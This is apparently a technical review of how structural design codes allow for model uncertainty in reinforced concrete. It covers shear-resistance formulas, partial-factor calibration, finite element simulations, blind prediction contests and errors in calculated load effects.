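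But the errors for the 200 beams in the 2013 study varied with the amount of reinforcement, so Sýkora and colleagues calculated separate factors of about 0.9 for lightly reinforced beams, 1.1 for moderately reinforced ones and 1.7 for heavily reinforced ones. An engineer who used 0.9 for a heavily reinforced beam would get nearly twice the resistance that a factor of 1.7 gives. The heavily reinforced beams had an average of 0.76 and a V of 0.20, so about 98% of such beams would be weaker than the calculated resistance divided by 0.9. The factor on the strength of the steel would reduce this percentage somewhat. Only eight of the 200 beams were heavily reinforced, too few to have much effect on the overall statistics.

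Even the overall factor depends on how the tests are averaged. The Annex D average for the 200 beams was 1.32, with a V of 0.34. *Uncertainty in Shear Resistance of Reinforced Concrete Beams with Stirrups* (Krejsa, Holický and Sýkora, 2014) gives an average of 1.63 and a V of 0.32 for the same formula and beams, apparently because it counts each beam equally. With α at 0.32, the factor is 1.15 using the first pair of values and 0.91 using the second.

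Krejsa and colleagues also tested three formulas from fib's 2010 Model Code, which become more detailed from Level 1 to Level 3. They removed one beam as an outlier for these formulas.

| Formula | Average θ, all beams | V, all beams | Average θ, light stirrups | Average θ, moderate | Average θ, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurocode 2 | 1.63 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| Model Code, Level 1 | 2.23 | 0.27 | 2.43 | 1.80 | 1.08 |
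| Model Code, Level 2 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 2.05 | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| Model Code, Level 3 | 1.11 | 0.22 | 1.13 | 1.11 | 0.82 |

Level 3 adds the concrete's contribution to that of the stirrups. This weakens the correlation between θ and stirrup strength from −0.75 to −0.13 and makes the averages for light and moderate stirrups almost equal. However, Level 3 still overestimates the strength of the eight heavily reinforced beams, for which the researchers make no recommendation. θ also now falls somewhat as beams become deeper.

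With α at 0.32, the Level 3 formula would get a factor of 1.18, compared with 0.91 for the Eurocode formula. The better formula has the higher factor because it has much less hidden caution, but it still lets the design use more of a beam's real strength. Dividing by these factors gives a design resistance of 77% of the average tested strength with Level 3 and 68% with the Eurocode formula.

### Shear without stirrups

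Many floors, slab bridges and tunnel roofs have no stirrups, so engineers calculate their shear strength with the formula that has the least physical basis. Miguel, Fernández and colleagues (2023) trace the first-generation Eurocode formula to an empirical expression that Zsutty proposed in 1968 after analysing beam tests. Code writers later added a coefficient for member size and a term for axial force.

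Yu's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Reliability analysis and partial safety format calibration*, explains that code writers typically calibrate the general concrete factor, γC, on members in compression. The error in column formulas has a coefficient of variation (V) of less than 0.1, so a factor derived from columns makes little allowance for the much larger error in shear.

Slobbe and colleagues calculated what the factor for shear should be. They compared the Eurocode formula with a Level 2 formula from the 2010 Model Code. The Model Code formula takes account of the strain in the member, which affects how wide the cracks open:

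VR = kv × √fc × z × b

kv = 0.4 / (1 + 1500 × εx) × 1300 / (1000 + kdg × z)

Here z is the distance between the tension and compression forces in millimetres, b is the width, εx is the lengthwise strain at mid-depth, and kdg depends on the size of the stones in the concrete. Doubling the strain from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowers the calculated strength by 30%. If kdg is 1, raising z from 200 to 900 mm lowers the strength per unit of area by 37%.

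The researchers found the average and scatter of θ for each formula from the same 744 tests. For each imaginary member, they calculated the design resistance with a trial factor and worked out the loads the member would be allowed to carry if the designer used all of that resistance. They then calculated the member's reliability under those loads. They adjusted the factor until the reliability of all the designs was as close as possible to a one-year β of 4.7, giving more weight to common combinations of load.

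The designs for the Eurocode formula covered 60 members, combining five depths from 150 to 750 mm, four concrete strengths and three amounts of steel. Each member had 252 combinations of permanent load with traffic, snow, wind or floor loads, giving 15,120 designs.

| | Eurocode 2 | Model Code 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average θ | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| V | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Multiplier for a characteristic resistance | 0.85 | 1.08 |
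| Optimal factor after applying the multiplier | 1.53 | 1.36 |
| Equivalent factor on the printed formula | 1.80 | 1.27 |

The factor required for the printed formula is the optimal factor divided by the multiplier. For Eurocode 2 this is 1.80, but the code uses 1.5, so it allows 20% more shear resistance than the target reliability justifies.

Slobbe and colleagues call this result surprising and could not explain it satisfactorily, partly because they had too little information about how the formula was developed. They conclude that members designed with it are on average well below the target, if the tests represent the members engineers actually build. Leaving out traffic loads, which are the most demanding, lowers the factor only to 1.68.

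The one-year target of 4.7 may overstate the shortfall. It assumes that failures in different years are independent, which is not entirely true because a weak slab stays weak from one year to the next. JCSS recommends a one-year β of 4.2 for the same class of consequences, which would require a smaller factor.

The tests, however, may make the formula look better than it is. Most specimens were less than 500 mm deep, and the researchers believe that large members with little steel are underrepresented. Earlier studies found that θ falls with depth, so the formula is likely to be least safe for these members. The calibration does not account for this because it uses the same average and scatter of θ for every member. When the researchers replaced the 60 members with a single one, 300 mm deep, the optimal factor was still 1.53. Using a single member simplifies the calculation, but the result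 does not show that one factor suits every depth.

In the reliability calculation, model error accounted for 25% to 75% of α² (the squared sensitivity factors, which add up to 1 over all the variables), and generally for more than 90% of the resistance part.

### The reward for a more accurate formula

At the same target reliability, the Model Code formula gives design resistances about 13% higher on average than the Eurocode formula. The Model Code formula is the more conservative of the two, with an average θ of 1.34 against 1.14, but calibration removes this difference in averages. If a formula always predicted exactly half the real strength, code writers could double its results without reducing safety.

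They cannot remove scatter in this way, because nobody knows in advance which members will be weaker than predicted. As a rough calculation, if θ were the only uncertain part of the resistance, with α = 0.8 and β = 3.8, the design value would be 48% of the average strength for a V of 0.24 and 55% for a V of 0.19. Reducing V from 0.24 to 0.19 would therefore raise the design value by 15%. The full calibration gives a slightly smaller gain because it includes other uncertainties and a particular mix of members.

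Other studies cited by Slobbe and colleagues found different values for the scatter, with a V of 0.21 or 0.28 for the Eurocode formula and between 0.11 and 0.19 for the Model Code formula. The Model Code formula was more accurate in all of them, but how much more accurate depends on which tests are used.

The 13% also depends on the strength of the concrete. The factor of 1.36 comes from designs with concrete of 20 and 40 MPa. Including 60 and 80 MPa raises it to 1.50, because the formula's result drops suddenly at 70 MPa, where the treatment of the stones in the concrete changes. Two members with concrete of 69.9 and 70.1 MPa have practically the same real strength but quite different calculated strengths, so no single factor can suit both. Removing an unrealistic jump from a formula can therefore help as much as reducing its random error.

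In *Model uncertainties and partial safety factors of strain-based approaches for structural concrete*, Yu, Simões and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern for punching. Their more refined calculations had less scatter than the simpler ones and were also less conservative on average. If a code applied the same factor to both, the refined calculations would tend to give a higher design resistance because they are less conservative, whether or not the reduction in scatter justified it.

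Using the same factor for every formula can also remove the benefit of a more accurate one. With concrete of 20 to 40 MPa, the printed Model Code formula needs a factor of only 1.27, while the Eurocode formula needs 1.80. Using 1.5 for both gives too little resistance with the accurate Model Code formula and too much with the inaccurate Eurocode one. Nadolski and Sykora complain that for steel, too, partial factors barely reflect the considerable effort researchers put into better formulas.

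### What the second-generation Eurocode 2 changed

The new Eurocode 2 replaces the empirical formula for shear without stirrups. According to *Validation of CSCT Strain-based Shear Failure Criteria for Prestressed Concrete Members*, the new rules come from the critical shear crack theory, in which a member's strength depends on how wide the decisive crack opens and how rough its faces are. A wider crack transmits less force, and larger stones make its faces rougher. In the theory, deep members are relatively weak because their cracks open wider at the same strain. The older formula represented this effect only with a fitted coefficient.

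The rules for punching have the same basis. *EN 1992-1-1:2023* (2025), an article on the new punching design, describes how a mechanical model replaced the earlier empirical methods. Designers now check the slab along a line half an effective depth from the column face, instead of two effective depths away, and account for the aggregate in the concrete.

Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete*, explain that γV replaces the concrete factor γC in all formulas for shear and punching without shear reinforcement. γV is 1.4 for ordinary design and fatigue, and 1.15 for accidents. γC stays at 1.5 for other ordinary checks.

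Annex A of the code gives the statistics behind γV, including those for model error:

| Quantity | Average relative to design assumption | V |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder strength of the concrete | 1.18 | 0.10 |
| Strength in the structure relative to cylinders | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Effective depth, for a nominal 200 mm | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Model error | 1.10 | 0.107 |
| Lesser influences | – | 0.046 |
| Resistance as a whole | 1.085 | 0.137 |

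The average for the whole resistance is the cube root of (1.18 × 0.95), multiplied by 0.95 for the depth and 1.10 for the model error. The last row gives the factor of 1.40.

The scatter of 0.107 is less than half of what Slobbe and colleagues found for the old shear formula. Putting the old formula's average of 1.14 and V of 0.24 into the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.9. (This is only a rough figure, because the combined scatter then exceeds the method's limit of 0.20.)

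The better formula may not account for all of the difference, because the 0.107 comes from punching. If the true V for ordinary shear were 0.15, the same calculation would give 1.56 instead of 1.40. Other researchers can at least use the published statistics to repeat the calculation with shear tests, which they could not do for the old factor of 1.5.

Designers can also use these statistics to adjust the factor for a particular member. An error of a few millimetres in the position of the steel matters less in a thick slab, so for an effective depth of 600 mm the annex's formulas give an average depth of 0.976 times the nominal value, with a V of 0.024. The calculated γV falls from 1.40 to 1.33. This reduction comes entirely from the statistics for dimensions. To lower the allowance for model error as well, a designer would need test evidence for slabs of that depth.

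## What changes when the model is a computer simulation?

A code formula gives the strength of one kind of member in one kind of failure. Some structures fit no formula, such as a wall with large openings or an old bridge whose reinforcement doesn't follow modern rules. For these, engineers increasingly use nonlinear finite element analysis. They divide a digital model of the structure into small elements and give each one a material law, a rule for how concrete or steel responds as it stretches, crushes, cracks or yields. The program then raises the load in small steps and, at each step, adjusts the displacements until the forces in all the elements balance. The highest load it reaches is the calculated resistance.

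### One check for the whole structure

The ordinary check Ed ≤ Rd applies to one cross-section at a time, with action effects from a linear analysis, which assumes that nothing cracks or yields. *Nonlinear Numerical Analyses of Reinforced Concrete Structures* (Castaldo, Gino and Mancini, 2021) calls this a local check. It ignores a structure's ability to redistribute forces. For example, if the steel over the middle support of a continuous beam yields, the spans on either side can take more of the load, so the beam may carry much more than the load at which its first section reaches its limit.

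A nonlinear simulation includes this redistribution. The internal forces then depend on the strength of every part, and engineers can no longer calculate action effects first and resistances afterwards. They compare the design load on the whole structure with a single design resistance:

Rd = Rsim / (γR × γRd)

where Rsim is the simulated resistance, γR covers variation in materials and sometimes dimensions, and γRd covers error in the simulation.

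One way to find γR takes two simulations, one with average material strengths and one with characteristic strengths. Suppose they give 1,000 kN and 850 kN. For a lognormal resistance the coefficient of variation is

VR = ln(1000/850) / 1.65 = 0.098

and γR is exp(0.8 × 3.8 × 0.098), or 1.35. With the γRd of 1.06 that EN 1992-2 recommends, the design resistance is 1000/(1.35 × 1.06), or 699 kN. With a γRd of 1.3 it is 570 kN.

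Two simulations can miss a change in how the structure fails. Castaldo, Gino and Mancini simulated a T-shaped beam 30 times with randomly varied material strengths. In some runs it failed in bending, and in others the concrete crushed in shear near the supports. They therefore recommend two preliminary runs, one with average concrete and weak steel, and one with weak concrete and average steel. If the beam fails differently in the two runs, they divide the resistance by a further factor of 1.15.

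### Model uncertainty and modelling uncertainty

Two engineers who apply the Eurocode shear formula to the same beam should get the same answer, but they probably won't if they simulate it, because each has to choose a program, the size and type of the elements, the material laws, the supports and the point at which the forces count as balanced. They also need the concrete's tensile strength and its fracture energy (the energy needed to open a crack), which few people measure. Often they know only the compressive strength and estimate the other two from general rules.

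The ratio of measured to simulated strength therefore reflects the engineer's decisions as well as the program. Sýkora and colleagues include in it the effects of simplified physics, numerical approximation, and differences in how users interpret complex software, including users' mistakes. They suggest the term "modelling uncertainty" when the error includes human factors and "model uncertainty" when it does not.

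The distinction affects how much scatter researchers should expect. If one experienced analyst follows the same written procedure for every test, the scatter measures something close to model uncertainty, but if a group of analysts each make their own choices, it measures modelling uncertainty, which should be larger. A code's factor has to suit whoever does the calculation, so it seems to need the larger figure unless the code also prescribes the procedure.

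Partial factors do not cover gross error, but the boundary between gross error and modelling uncertainty is not clear. For example, an engineer might assume that two layers of concrete act as one when they can separate, and many competent colleagues might make the same choice.

### The Turin studies

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino tried to measure the effect of such choices in *Assessment of the Partial Safety Factor Related to Resistance Model Uncertainties* (Castaldo, Gino and colleagues, 2020). They used 21 published tests on reinforced concrete walls, deep beams and panels under a steadily increasing load, although their tables list only 20. They simulated each test nine times, pairing each of three commercial programs with each of three laws for concrete in tension, for a total of 189 simulations.

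The tension law matters because cracked concrete still carries some tension between the cracks, where it grips the steel bars. In the "brittle" law, the tension drops to zero as soon as the concrete cracks. In the "plastic" law, the concrete keeps its full tensile strength however far it stretches. In the third law, the tension declines gradually, at a rate the researchers adjusted to fit the experiments.

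The average θ ranged from 0.84 to 1.07, depending on the program and the tension law. An engineer might choose any of the nine models, so the researchers treated them as equally likely and combined them into one result. They took each model's own results as a prior, updated it with the results of the other eight, and averaged the nine updated distributions. This gave an average θ of 1.01 and a V of 0.12. With α at 0.32 and β at 3.8, γRd is 1.15.

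The update is puzzling because it raised all nine averages, whose mean had been only 0.95. Even the highest rose, from 1.07 to 1.10, although the other eight models had lower averages and should have pulled it down. Pooling the nine sets of results without updating gives an average of about 0.95 and a V of about 0.14, which leads to a γRd of 1.25. The 1.15 may therefore be too low, even for the tests on which it is based.

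The second study concerns cyclic loads, which push a structure back and forth as an earthquake does. In *Resistance model uncertainty in non-linear finite element analyses* (2020), Castaldo, Gino and colleagues simulated each of 17 walls in 18 ways, 306 simulations in all. The 18 ways combined two programs, the same three tension laws, and three values for the stiffness that concrete keeps against sliding along a crack.

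The choices made a large difference. One wall, 1.3 m high, failed at 116 kN, while its 18 simulated strengths ranged from 88 to 174 kN. For all the walls, V was 0.13 and the average θ was 0.88, so the simulations tended to overestimate strength. The calculated γRd is 1.33, and Castaldo and colleagues propose 1.35. Here the updating left the overall average unchanged, as expected.

Much of the overestimate comes from the plastic tension law. The six models that use it have an average θ of 0.79, while the other twelve average about 0.93. Castaldo and colleagues describe the plastic and brittle laws as non-physical bounds, yet the plastic law receives a third of the total weight in the calculation. If few engineers would use the plastic law, the factor of 1.35 is too cautious.

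Other features of the study make the factor too low. The researchers adjusted the gradual tension law and one of the three stiffness values to fit each wall, which a designer can't do for a structure that nobody has tested. They also justify the α of 0.32 by comparing the V of 0.13 with a V of 0.15 for concrete strength. But these walls failed when their steel yielded and the concrete then crushed, and steel strength varies much less than concrete strength. If materials and dimensions gave a wall's resistance a V of only 0.08, model error would be the dominant uncertainty and would need a larger share of β. Raising α to 0.8 gives a factor of 1.69.

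*Resistance Model Uncertainties in Plane Stress NLFEAs of Reinforced Concrete Systems* (Castaldo, Gino and Mancini, 2023) covers eight of the same walls and names the two programs as ATENA and DIANA. For these walls, V within a single model averaged 0.07. An engineer who tested only one set of assumptions would therefore see about half the scatter that the full study found.

All these specimens were also statically determinate, meaning that their supports allowed only one distribution of forces. Such specimens cannot show how forces redistribute, yet engineers use a global check largely because it accounts for redistribution. Sýkora and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that the scatter may be larger where redistribution matters, because simulations predict a structure's strength better than they predict how far it can deform.

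### Is 1.06 enough?

Sýkora and colleagues considered the factor of 1.06 in EN 1992-2 rather low. They suggested about 1.3, based on an average θ of 1 and a V of 0.2, but only as a first approximation because the evidence was so inconsistent. For simulated shear failures, the JCSS model code recommended an average θ of 1.4 and a V of 0.25, which gives a factor of 0.97. A review of earlier prediction exercises put the average as low as 0.7 and V as high as 0.4 for the hardest cases, which gives a factor of 2.3.

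Researchers have since made several calibrations against tests. The 2021 chapter by Castaldo and colleagues lists two from outside Turin, one by Červenka, Červenka and Kadlec and one by Engen and colleagues. Both used three-dimensional simulations under steadily increasing load.

| Source | Average θ | V | γRd (α = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 1992-2 | – | – | 1.06 |
| Engen and colleagues, all failures | 1.10 | 0.11 | 1.04 |
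| Engen and colleagues, steel yields | 1.04 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| Červenka and colleagues, all failures | 0.98 | 0.08 | 1.13 |
| Červenka and colleagues, bending | 1.07 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Turin, steadily increasing load | 1.01 | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| Turin, cyclic load | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| Sýkora and colleagues, first approximation | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.28 |

(Červenka and colleagues published slightly higher factors, 1.16 for all failures and 1.01 for bending. These match an α of 0.4.)

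The factor of 1.06 is enough where the steel yields well before the structure fails, as in most bending failures. For a mixture of failure types, two of the three calibrations under steadily increasing load give a higher factor. For walls under cyclic load, 1.06 is clearly too low.

A single factor for all simulations is hard to defend. Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues write in *Uncertainty in the Simulation of Concrete Fracture and Comparison with Blind Competitions* that a calibrated factor is valid only for the material model or program investigated. The Turin group nevertheless aimed for a general value, and an earlier version of its static study is titled *Toward fib model code 2020* (Castaldo, Gino and colleagues, 2019).

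### Predicting before the test

All these calibrations used experiments whose results were already known. In a blind prediction contest, the organisers publish the details of a specimen, collect predictions, and only then load it to failure.

Jaeger and Marti ran one such contest on the shear strength of reinforced concrete slabs. From this and similar contests, Sýkora and colleagues put the average ratio of measured to predicted strength at about 1.15. V was usually between 0.05 and 0.3 but reached 0.6 in exceptional cases. After a later contest on four slab strips in tension, *Predicting the responses of reinforced concrete slab strips subjected to axial tension* concluded that modelling cracked slabs was still a significant challenge, even for experienced researchers.

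The spread was far greater in a contest that Michael Collins and Evan Bentz organised at the University of Toronto in 2015. The specimen was a strip of very thick slab, 4 m deep and 250 mm wide, on supports 19 m apart. One side of the strip had stirrups and the other had none. Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020) explain in *Shear Behavior of Thick Slabs* that they wanted to extend earlier experiments on the effect of size to the scale of today's large structures.

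The side without stirrups failed at 685 kN. The 66 predictions ranged from 250 to 3,773 kN, so the highest was 15 times the lowest. A designer who relied on the highest prediction would have needed a factor of 5.5 just to reduce it to the measured failure load.

Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues report in *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics* that the organisers chose their entry as the overall winner. They had predicted 745 kN, 9% too high, using ATENA, the program that their company develops. After the contest they repeated the simulation with elements of 50, 100, 200 and 400 mm. The predicted strength ranged from 646 to 906 kN with the simpler of two element types, and from 603 to 784 kN with the more complex type. For these runs they also raised the stiffness of the cracked concrete against sliding. They then kept the mesh fixed and varied the tensile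 strength and fracture energy at random across the strip. In 32 simulations the strength ranged from 544 to 907 kN and averaged 690 kN.

So even an expert with a good program could not count on an error as small as 9%. The winners chose their elements using experience from earlier validations, which probably helped, but other reasonable choices would have changed the answer by much more than 9%.

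### How much of a good prediction is luck?

Xu, Dönmez and colleagues argue in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* (2023) that such contests are essentially a lottery. They studied one from 2021, in which the University of California, Berkeley, tested a beam 3.56 m deep and 59 participants submitted predictions. The participants knew the required compressive strength of the concrete but not its tensile strength or fracture energy. The winning prediction for the side without stirrups was only 2.7% off.

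Xu and colleagues showed how much the missing properties mattered by simulating the beam with three sets of values for them, all realistic and consistent with the measured compressive strength. The predicted strengths were 511, 673 and 884 kN, which exceeded the measured load of about 494 kN by 3%, 36% and 79%. The program, mesh and analysts were the same in all three simulations.

From the scatter in earlier shear tests, they estimated the chance of a prediction within 2.7% at between 0.14% and 8.5%, with 0.9% as the most realistic figure. If each of the 59 participants had an independent chance of 0.9%, the probability that at least one of them would come that close is

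1 − 0.991⁵⁹ = 0.41

So the winning entry is weak evidence that its method, a fairly simple analysis of cross-sections, is better than the others. (Xu and colleagues say that this kind of analysis also won in Toronto, but Cervenka and colleagues' account conflicts with this.) The same argument applies to Xu and colleagues' own simulation, because they waited until after the test to choose the set of properties that gave 511 kN. They accept that the close fit does not validate their method, and claim only that a poor blind prediction would not have disproved it.

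The contests provide useful evidence, even if they have been called a lottery. Although one winning entry shows little about a method, the spread of all the entries shows how uncertain a prediction is when engineers have only the usual information. Designers of new structures have similarly limited information, because they normally specify the compressive strength of the concrete and little else.

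### The same team, with and without the answer

Cervenka and colleagues provide the best comparison because their team made both kinds of prediction. They report how their simulations performed on eight tests in five contests. They used the same program as the calibration by Červenka, Červenka and Kadlec, which covered 33 members with known results. The last column below is the measured strength divided by the predicted strength, calculated from the reported errors.

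| Contest and test | Error in prediction | Measured/predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, without stirrups | +6% | 0.94 |
| Toronto, with stirrups | −8.5% | 1.09 |
| Berkeley beam, without stirrups | −25% | 1.33 |
| Berkeley beam, with stirrups | −22% | 1.28 |
| Berkeley column, cyclic load | +16% | 0.86 |
| Delft prestressed beam, first | +69% | 0.59 |
| Delft prestressed beam, second | +8% | 0.93 |
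| Beam with steel fibres | +30% | 0.77 |

(The errors for the large beams appear to allow for self-weight, which would explain why the first is 6% and not 9%.)

The average ratio is 0.98, the same as in the calibration with known results, but V is about 0.26, more than three times the calibration's 0.08. With α at 0.32, this raises the factor from 1.13 to about 1.4.

Eight tests is a small sample, and contest organisers tend to pick specimens that are hard to predict. Each result also includes random variation in the material, which γR should cover. But even if the materials contributed a V of 0.15, the remaining scatter would be √(0.26² − 0.15²), or 0.21. This is close to the 0.2 on which Sýkora and colleagues based their proposed factor of 1.3.

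### Why blind predictions scatter more

Cervenka and colleagues warn that analysts who know the result may adjust material or numerical settings until the simulation agrees with it. This can happen without dishonesty. When nobody has measured the tensile strength or the fracture energy, several values are defensible, and it is natural to prefer one that reproduces the known result. These adjustments reduce the measured scatter without making the simulation more accurate for the next structure, whose strength is unknown.

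Knowing the test result also exposes mistakes in how the analyst represented the structure. The first Delft beam consisted of precast concrete with a top layer cast later, and the team assumed that the two were firmly joined. In the test, the joint between them was the critical location. When the team added a weak joint to the simulation, its results agreed very well with the test. Without the test, they would have had no reason to look for the mistake. Even divided by the 1.27 in EN 1992-2, which covers materials and model together, their original prediction would have been a third higher than the load the beam carried.

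The team predicted that the beam with steel fibres would fail in bending, but it failed in shear. They had left the shear properties of the cracked concrete at the program's default values. At Berkeley, they allowed for shrinkage of the concrete, which alone lowered the predicted strength by about 25%. When they later left shrinkage out and used the default settings, the error fell to 12%. Allowing for shrinkage sounds like the more careful choice, and few reviewers would have objected to it before the test.

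Fixed rules would remove some of this freedom. Cervenka and colleagues want clear formulas for every property that analysts have to estimate, and they want those formulas to stay the same throughout a calibration. Sýkora and colleagues expect guidelines on assumptions, validation and reporting to reduce the scatter, and propose levels of uncertainty that depend on the complexity of the task and the experience of the user. A factor of about 1.15 could then be reasonable for an experienced team that applies a validated procedure to a structure similar to those in its tests. The blind predictions support a factor of 1.3 or more for an engineer who makes the choices from scratch on an unfamiliar structure.

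## How is error in the calculated load effects covered?

Most engineers use the ordinary check, with forces and moments from a linear analysis, rather than simulating a whole structure up to failure. Tests on single beams and columns show errors in the resistance formulas but not in the analysis. The factor γSd covers errors in the analysis, and it is based on much less evidence.

### A known load, wrongly distributed

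Suppose a beam spans 10 m between two walls that hold its ends, and it carries exactly 24 kN per metre. For the forces to balance, the moment at either end plus the moment at midspan must equal 24 × 10²/8, or 300 kNm. How this total is split between them depends on stiffness. If the walls are rigid, each end carries 200 kNm and midspan carries 100 kNm. If the walls give a little, the ends might each carry 170 kNm and midspan 130 kNm.

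An engineer who assumed rigid walls would calculate the wrong moments even with the correct load. The ratio of true to calculated moment, θ, would be 0.85 at the ends and 1.30 at midspan. For load effects, unlike resistance, a θ above 1 is unsafe because the true value exceeds the calculated one.

If the beam simply rested on two supports, it would be statically determinate, and the midspan moment would be 300 kNm however stiff it was. Continuous bridges and most concrete frames are statically indeterminate, and their calculated moments depend on assumptions about stiffness, joints and supports.

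No single stiffness value is cautious throughout such structures, because a softer wall reduces the load effects at the ends of the beam but increases them in the middle. BSI's text of EN 1990 therefore specifies average stiffnesses in most cases, whereas engineers would use a low characteristic value for strength. An average stiffness contains no margin, so γSd has to provide it.

A multiplier covers this error imperfectly. With rigid walls, the calculated moment is zero about 2.1 m from each end, where the beam changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. With the softer walls, the real moment there is 30 kNm, but multiplying the calculated zero by 1.15 still gives zero. The minimum reinforcement that codes require regardless of the calculated moment gives some protection at such points.

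The errors also vary across a structure, and in the example they even have opposite signs. JCSS treats errors at different points as only partly correlated, because conditions usually differ between those points.

### Errors in the load model

A load model estimates the load itself. For wind, it converts a reference pressure into the pressure on a particular wall, using coefficients for the terrain, the building's shape and its dynamic response. If the shape coefficient is 20% too low, so is the calculated wind load, and even a perfect analysis of the frame will give wind moments 20% too low. The moments from the building's own weight will be unaffected, whereas an error in the analysis can affect the moments from both wind and weight.

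Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, keep the two errors apart. In slightly simplified form, their safety margin is

g = p × θR × R − θS × [(1 − a) × G + a × θQ × Q]

where p is the size of the member, R the material strength and θR the error in the resistance formula. G is the permanent load, Q the variable load, and a sets the variable load's share of the total. The load-model error θQ multiplies only the variable load, while the load-effect error θS multiplies everything in the square brackets.

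| Quantity | Average | V |
|---|---|---|
| Load-effect error, frames | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Load-model error, floor loads | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Load-model error, wind | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Load-model error, snow | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Self-weight of concrete | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Largest wind load in 50 years | 1.00 | 0.14 |

By these figures, the error in the wind formula varies nearly twice as much as the 50-year wind. The real snow load averages 81% of the calculated load, so the snow model overestimates it.

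Slobbe and colleagues divide the uncertainty differently. They give the wind coefficients for exposure, pressure and dynamic response separate V values of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, and add a further model error of 0.10. Combined, these come to about 0.31, compared with 0.26 in the table. Treating the 0.10 as the whole error of the wind model would badly underestimate it.

Because γSd may also cover load-model error, that error could be counted twice. Köhler and colleagues define the characteristic value of a variable load from the product of the load and its model error, so the value already includes some allowance for the error before the engineer applies any factor.

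### Is 1.05 to 1.15 enough?

EN 1990 suggests a γSd between 1.05 and 1.15 for "most common cases" and lets each country change this range. It does not explain where the range comes from.

One way to check it is to calculate the factor from the scatter. The design value of a load effect lies above the average, so for a lognormal error

γSd = μ × exp(α × β × V)

If load-effect error is a secondary uncertainty, its α is 0.4 times the usual 0.7, or 0.28. With β at 3.8, an average of 1 and a V of 0.10, γSd is exp(0.28 × 3.8 × 0.10), or 1.11. The γSd range of 1.05 to 1.15 corresponds to a V between about 0.05 and 0.13.

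But load-effect error is not always secondary. Consider a heavy concrete structure that carries little besides its own weight. Self-weight has a V of only 0.05, and adding a load-effect error of 0.10 raises the total to √(0.05² + 0.10²), or 0.112. Köhler and colleagues put the average self-weight of concrete about 2% above its characteristic value, so the full load factor is

exp(0.7 × 3.8 × 0.112) / 0.98 = 1.37

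The calculated factor is close to the recommended 1.35 for permanent loads. Without the load-effect error it would be 1.17, so the error raises the factor by 18%, slightly more than the top of the suggested range. By this calculation, more than half of the margin on self-weight covers possible error in the analysis rather than the chance that the concrete is heavier than expected.

For a member that carries only wind, the same load-effect error hardly matters. Wind and its load model already have a combined V of 0.295, which the load-effect error raises to 0.312. The factor grows by about 4%. (This is a rough figure, because it treats the extreme wind as lognormal.)

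Most members carry a mixture of loads, so a γSd of 1.05 to 1.15 is reasonable if the scatter, V, is 0.10. If V were 0.15, the heavy concrete structure would need an increase of 33% instead of 18%.

### Where the 0.10 comes from

Slobbe and colleagues use the same average of 1.0 and V of 0.10 for load-effect error, citing a recommended model for shear forces in frames. Köhler and colleagues took their figures from the committee work that became JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024). According to that report, its annex of probabilistic models reflects the present state of knowledge in the Eurocode committees. The use of 0.10 in two calibrations therefore shows that specialists accept the number, not that two studies measured it.

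Slobbe and colleagues label their model errors for permanent load (V = 0.05) and traffic (V = 0.142) as expert judgement, but their scatter for the shear formula comes from tests.

Setting the average at exactly 1.0 also assumes that engineers' analyses overestimate and underestimate load effects about equally. The scatter of 0.10 applies to frames, but JCSS expects scatter to depend on the type of structure, and distinguishes frames from plates (such as floor slabs), shells and solid bodies. Analysing a slab involves estimating how far a load spreads sideways as well as along the span, so 0.10 may be too low for slabs.

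### Why there are so few measurements

Engineers can measure a beam's resistance by loading it until it breaks, but they can't directly measure the bending moment inside a structure. Strain gauges glued to the surface measure strain, and converting that to moment requires the stiffness of the member, which in concrete changes as cracks form. The result therefore depends on some of the same assumptions as the analysis being checked.

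Load cells under the supports are better. For a continuous beam on three supports, the measured reactions are enough to work out the moment anywhere along it. In a building where beams and columns are cast together, there is no gap for a load cell. Testing a whole frame to failure also costs far more than testing one beam.

Malja, Nussbaumer and Muttoni (2024), at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), have tried to get around the shortage. In *Model uncertainties in action effects and load bearing capacity calculation*, they observe that nobody had properly investigated load-effect error in statically indeterminate concrete structures, although resistance had been studied extensively. They derive the behaviour of indeterminate systems from published experiments, which gives them enough cases for statistics. This is possible in principle because a test on a single member records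 how it deforms as the load rises, and the deformations of the members determine how a larger structure distributes its load.

Malja and colleagues quantify the error separately for different mechanical models and types of failure, and also examine the error in the load-bearing capacity of the whole system. A single γSd does not vary with the model or the type of failure. A linear analysis that neglects cracking and a nonlinear one that models it should have different errors, yet under EN 1990 they would normally get the same factor.

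The study is part of a doctoral thesis, *Influence of model uncertainty and long term deformations in action effects calculation* (Malja, 2024), which also covers columns and other compressed members under sustained load. Concrete keeps shortening for years under load, and a column that shortens more than its neighbours passes some of its load to them. The forces in a building can therefore drift from the calculated ones long after a laboratory test would have ended.

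### Treating both sides together

Even less information is available for bridges in which steel girders and a concrete deck act as one. Martinolli and Taras (2025), in *Evaluation of Modelling-Dependent Action and Resistance Sided Uncertainties for Composite Girder Bridges*, note that proposed values of model error for these bridges are limited. They built a nonlinear computer model of a bridge girder, validated it against experiments, and used it to assess the simplified models that designers apply. They examined regions near midspan, where the deck is in compression, and over the supports, where it is in tension. They also varied the inputs at random to measure the resulting scatter.

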